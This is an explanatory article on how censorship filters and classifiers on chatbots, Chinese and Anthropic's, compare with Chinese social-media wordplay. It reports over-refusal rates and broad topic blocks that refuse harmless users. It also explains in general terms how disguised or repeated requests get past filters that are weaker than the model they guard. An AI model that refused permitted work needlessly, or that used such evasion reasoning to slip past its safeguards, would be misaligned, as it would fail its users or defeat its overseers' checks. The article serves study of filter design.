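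Further training on extremist posts made the models better at this, even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology. If models learn something general about how closed groups talk, a platform could train them on old codes and expect some improvement on new ones. De Kock and colleagues released 19.4 million posts, along with word lists checked by experts, so other teams can test this. The result is harder to apply to Weibo, where people who use a code usually don't belong to a closed group with a stable vocabulary.

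A third method is to look for words whose meaning has changed. Kruk, Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, train a small model on one community's posts and compare the list of numbers that represents each word before and after training. They measure the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The words with the lowest similarity have shifted most and are likely to be the community's slang.

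This is one of the few methods that might have caught "tulips" in 2022, because it doesn't need the code to sound or look like the word it replaces. If thousands of people suddenly wrote about tulips alongside banks, savings and police, the word's representation should change. But it would also change for innocent reasons, such as a new phone or television drama called *Tulips*, so a person would still have to check the results.

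An operator can describe the ways people disguise words instead of listing the words themselves. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, put a detailed list of these mechanisms into the prompts of three language models and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The models detected coded language better with this list than with any of four earlier lists or with none. The mechanisms change much more slowly than the words, so such a list should stay useful for longer than a blocklist. It would include allusion as a mechanism, but not the particular events people are currently alluding to.

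Methods that track changes in meaning need many examples to detect a pattern, so they may never find a code that only a few dozen friends share. They will find a code that spreads widely, but only after many people have read it. Running the search every hour instead of every week would shorten that delay, but each suggestion would rest on less evidence and reviewers would get more false alarms.

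## What changes when the reader is a chatbot

Two decades of Chinese wordplay may be of little use in predicting how people will get around the filters on AI assistants, because nearly all of it was written for human readers. A code that only one person uses would be pointless on Weibo, because nobody else could read it. But someone who disguises a question to a chatbot needs only the chatbot to understand it, so a one-person code could work, and a search for new slang would never find it.

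### Three jobs for a language model

How much the Chinese experience predicts depends on how the model is used. Almost all of it applies when a platform uses a model to check posts that people write for each other. The model replaces the keyword filter, but the writer still needs wording that other people understand and the software doesn't recognize. The mixed test results on disguised Chinese are most relevant to this use.

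A chatbot filter is often less capable than the model it protects. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for the company's model Claude Fable 5. Smaller AI classifiers check for requests about dangerous biology, and when one flags a request, the system sends it to a less capable model than Fable 5. A disguise helps the user only if the filter misses it and the stronger model can decode it. If neither can decode a pun, the request gets through but the answer is useless.

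Suppose the filter catches a disguised request with probability *D*, the model understands it with probability *U*, and a model that has understood it refuses with probability *R*. If these are independent, the user gets a useful answer with probability

(1 − *D*) × *U* × (1 − *R*)

This is Fillies and colleagues' formula with the model in place of the human reader and a possible refusal added. Suppose, with invented values, that the filter catches 40% of disguised requests, and the model understands 90% of the rest and refuses 80% of those it understands. The user then succeeds 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 11%, of the time. In reality, the filter and the model probably find many of the same disguises hard. If the filter understood everything the model does, and blocked whatever was forbidden, the user's chances would fall to zero. The danger comes from disguises that only the model can read.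 *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, which are language models trained to act as filters, and found that within each family the larger ones detected harmful content better. This suggests that small filters miss more of the disguises that the model can read.

In the third case, one model both reads the request and decides whether to answer, so there is no weaker reader to fool. Once the model has worked out what a request means, it can refuse, but it might still answer. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a Claude model without a filter blocked only 14% of a set of advanced attempts to get around its training. The other 86% succeeded, so the model must have understood those requests well enough to answer them. Its mistake was deciding to answer, and the history of puns that software couldn't read is little help in predicting that kind of mistake.

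Greater ability doesn't automatically fix this. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

### Five Chinese chatbots

Chinese companies train their chatbots to refuse some requests and also use separate filters. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters on five chatbots: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They presented their paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, at a security conference in February 2026.

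The team worked with three specialists in Chinese censorship to write 80 questions on potentially sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, a program typed all 240 versions into each chatbot five times, starting a new conversation for every question. The team also decrypted the traffic between its browser and the companies' servers so it could see text that arrived but never appeared on the screen.

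This helped because the same refusal can have different causes. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent the model's complete answer, which named Xi Jinping, but a filter then removed it, leaving only a warning about inappropriate content on the screen.

The filters acted at three stages. All five services could block a question before the chatbot did anything with it, and could cut off or remove an answer after it had started to arrive. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes also stopped after searching the web but before answering, and Baidu-Chat could stop before the search results arrived.

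The table shows how many of the 80 questions each service blocked at least once in five tries.

| Chatbot | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The same regulator oversees all five companies, but Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. Companies evidently interpret the rules for themselves, as they do on social media.

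Input blocking was very consistent. Qwen blocked 33 questions at this stage, each of them all five times, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Doubao were just as consistent. Output blocking was erratic. In 349 cases a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, but in only 29 of those did it block the answer all five times. This is probably because the input filter checks the same question every time, while the output filter checks an answer that the model words differently each time. An answer may mention a forbidden name in one run and leave it out in the next.

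The totals in the table therefore overstate how hard it was to get an answer. Baidu-Chat's 186 blocked questions were each asked five times, for 930 attempts. It blocked 504 of those, so even these questions got past the filters nearly half the time. The share was about the same on DeepSeek. A user could often get an answer by asking the same question again, without disguising it.

Ablove and colleagues conclude that the services still rely on older blocking methods. Every question blocked at the input stage contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own, as expected from a blocklist. A simple classifier could behave the same way, but the differences between languages also suggest blocklists. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but largely different ones in English. In English, Qwen blocked two questions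 about disputed territory that it usually answered in full in Chinese.

These filters also caught some of the old wordplay. Four of the five services blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in both forms of Chinese, and the title "The Song of Grass Mud Horse" set off DeepSeek's input filter. The models behind these services could probably have explained both. The companies had put a filter that recognises familiar strings in front of a model that can interpret far more, which is almost exactly the second case.

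Web searches make the censor's job even harder. The chatbots' search results included links to Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, so a model could draw on pages that China's national firewall blocks for its Chinese users. DeepSeek's filters let through 88% of answers when it skipped the search but only 22% when it completed one. DeepSeek may have searched mainly on the more sensitive questions, so the searches may not have caused the extra blocking.

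These figures come from one week in March 2025, and all five services have changed since. The team also chose questions to provoke censorship, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the filters interrupt ordinary conversations.

### Why companies keep both safeguards

Trained refusals were unreliable in the same tests. Questions that triggered a refusal at all did so in about three of five tries on average. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, lost his post. Once it called this a normal rotation of officials. The other four times it said that the authorities had dismissed him and mentioned reports of an affair. A company that can be fined for a single bad answer can't depend on training that works only most of the time.

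China's technical standard for chatbots allows for such lapses. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025, requires that at least 90% of a model's raw answers to a bank of test questions contain none of 31 listed risks, so a model could pass with up to 100 bad answers in 1,000. The standard separately requires companies to check what users type, with keywords, classifiers "and other means". Its testing guidance describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords that companies update at least once a week. Adding a new nickname to a list takes minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer and can change its other answers.

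The standard also penalises excessive blocking. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions meant to be refused, but no more than 5% of those meant to be answered. The second set covers China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a company can't pass by refusing every question that mentions politics. It needs a model that can tell an acceptable question about the Party from a forbidden one, which a blocklist does badly.

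How closely companies follow the standard is uncertain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts in its *Translation Snapshot* that firms racing to release new models will always heed such guidelines. But companies must register with the regulator before launching a public chatbot. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that 611 generative AI services had done so by November 2025.

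Filters are worth adding even where the law doesn't require them. Advanced attempts that succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone succeeded only 4.4% of the time when Anthropic put classifiers on its inputs and outputs. An output filter is especially useful against wordplay because, if the model answers a disguised question in plain language, the filter can catch the answer without decoding the question.

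### Political refusals in Chinese and foreign models

The largest published comparison of political refusals is *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a February 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models and examined everything the models returned, whether or not a filter was involved. Jennifer Pan is one of the three political scientists who set up their own Chinese forum in 2013.

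Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023 from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They tested nine models, four Chinese and five American. Seven dated from 2023, while DeepSeek and GPT-4o represented 2025. They held 100 separate conversations with most models and asked the questions in random order each time. They counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", a rule that agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

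When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

Two results don't fit the idea that Chinese models refuse more often merely because they are less capable or less informed. If they refused because the text they learned from leaves out forbidden events, the language of the question should matter a great deal. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The refusal rates of Chinese and American models were also much closer on 30 less sensitive topics, which the Chinese government allows people to discuss.

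ChatGLM, the most forthcoming Chinese model, was also the only one released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu treat this as only suggestive, since ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness. They say their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Getting a pun past Weibo's filter is enough to deliver the writer's message intact, but a chatbot that doesn't refuse a question may still give a false answer. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Such errors may come from deliberate training or from gaps in the model's knowledge.

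The researchers asked about political subjects openly, so their results don't show whether a model that recognised a pun would refuse to discuss it. But even BaiChuan, the strictest model, responded to 40% of the political questions, so recognising a subject doesn't always lead to a refusal.

### A community and a lone user

A disguised phrase on social media works only if enough people learn it, and by then the censors can find it too. A chatbot user can invent a wording, use it once and drop it. The wording doesn't have to be funny or memorable, and it never has to become common enough for a reviewer to notice.

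A chatbot user also learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, because the chatbot has to reply with something, whereas WeChat can block a message without telling the sender. Some services hide the reason for a refusal, however. DeepSeek's input filter produced a refusal that looked like the model's own, and Ablove and colleagues could tell the two apart only by examining the network traffic.

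Quick results make repeated attempts cheap. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each attempt independently had a 4.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 20% after five attempts and 89% after 50. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests may never work and users learn from their failures. But repeated attempts can still raise the chance of success, so a company that can't stop every attempt has good reason to limit how many each person makes.

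The company is well placed to do that because it can see every attempt from an account in order, including the failures. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. One odd question may look innocent, but 20 rewordings of the same refused question look much less innocent, even if the filter can't decode any of them. Under the Chinese standard, companies should announce that they will suspend service to users who enter illegal content repeatedly or a certain number of times in one day. Many Chinese chatbots also require a mainland phone number tied to an identity card, which makes it harder to open a second account, as on Chinese social media.

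Researchers have gotten around both Chinese and American chatbot filters, but sometimes the model's answers got worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that evading the filters could cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. A chatbot user who heavily disguises a request can therefore lose part of the answer, much as a Weibo writer who heavily disguises a post loses some readers.

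Timing favours the chatbot user. Deleting a post late can still keep it from most of its potential readers, but a chatbot's answer has only one intended reader, who may finish it within a minute. The output filters in Ablove's study often acted too late to prevent this. DeepSeek and Qwen had usually sent nearly the whole answer to the user's computer before blocking it. The company can then close the account or improve the filter, but it can't take the information back. Delay is one of the Chinese censor's best tools, but it helps a chatbot company only if the company holds the answer until it has finished checking it.

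A chatbot user who finds a wording that gets past the filter may post it online for others to copy. The wording is then more like a Weibo pun, because it spreads to many accounts and the company can read the same post and block the wording. The Chinese record is therefore a better guide to shared wordings than to private ones.

### How often chatbot filters are wrong

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for its filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from 2025, let through the 4.4% of attempts mentioned above. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by about 24%.

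Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a newer version of the filter on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most about 0.05% of queries were wrongly refused. That is half the rate of the 99.9% filter in the previous section's example. But Anthropic's filter covers a narrow group of subjects that few people ask about, while a Chinese political filter has to cover much of the news.

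The company also paid people to look for a method that would get detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. They found one such method in about 198,000 attempts on the newest version, five in 569,000 on the version before it, and 13 in 695,000 on the oldest. At the previous version's rate, they would have found one or two, so this result doesn't show that the newest version is any stronger. The counts also don't measure the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, because most attempts were failed experiments and anyone who finds a working method can reuse it.

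Context helped these filters, just as seeing the post above a comment helps a moderator. The oldest version checked questions and answers separately. When the team instead used a filter that read each answer together with its question, testers found less than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt.

The newest version also narrows the gap between a small filter and the strong model it guards. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers the guarded model computes while writing, multiplies each by a learned weight, and turns the sum into a probability of harm. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one strange word is unlikely to trigger it. In December the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

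The probe adds almost no computation, because the model already produces the internal numbers it uses. It could matter a great deal for wordplay, because if the model correctly interprets a pun, those numbers may reflect the pun's meaning. The probe can then use that meaning even when a separate small classifier would detect only a strange word. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this on Chinese puns, but they found that the probe and the separate classifier made different mistakes and worked better together than either did alone.

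Filters that anyone can download have much higher error rates in published tests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its model missed 19.5% of harmful English responses and wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless ones. Across 17 languages, including Chinese, it caught 92.5% of the harmful responses, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong. *Exstill* (2026) tested harmless prompts that sound harmful. Its own guard model wrongly flagged 9.8% of them, and three others flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. These numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because the tests cover many kinds of harm and contain far more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does.

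A developer may accept many wrongful refusals when a miss could be dangerous enough. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered the model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon. In terms of the earlier threshold formula, the harm from a miss was enormous. Passing blocked questions to a weaker model also reduced the harm from false alarms, since most users still got an answer. Such a broad block is harder to get past with a disguise, because the user has to hide that a question is about biology at all, but it also stops people who want help understanding a blood test.

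In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology still triggers them. The cybersecurity filter has been harder to narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that a new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the company released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at hacking.
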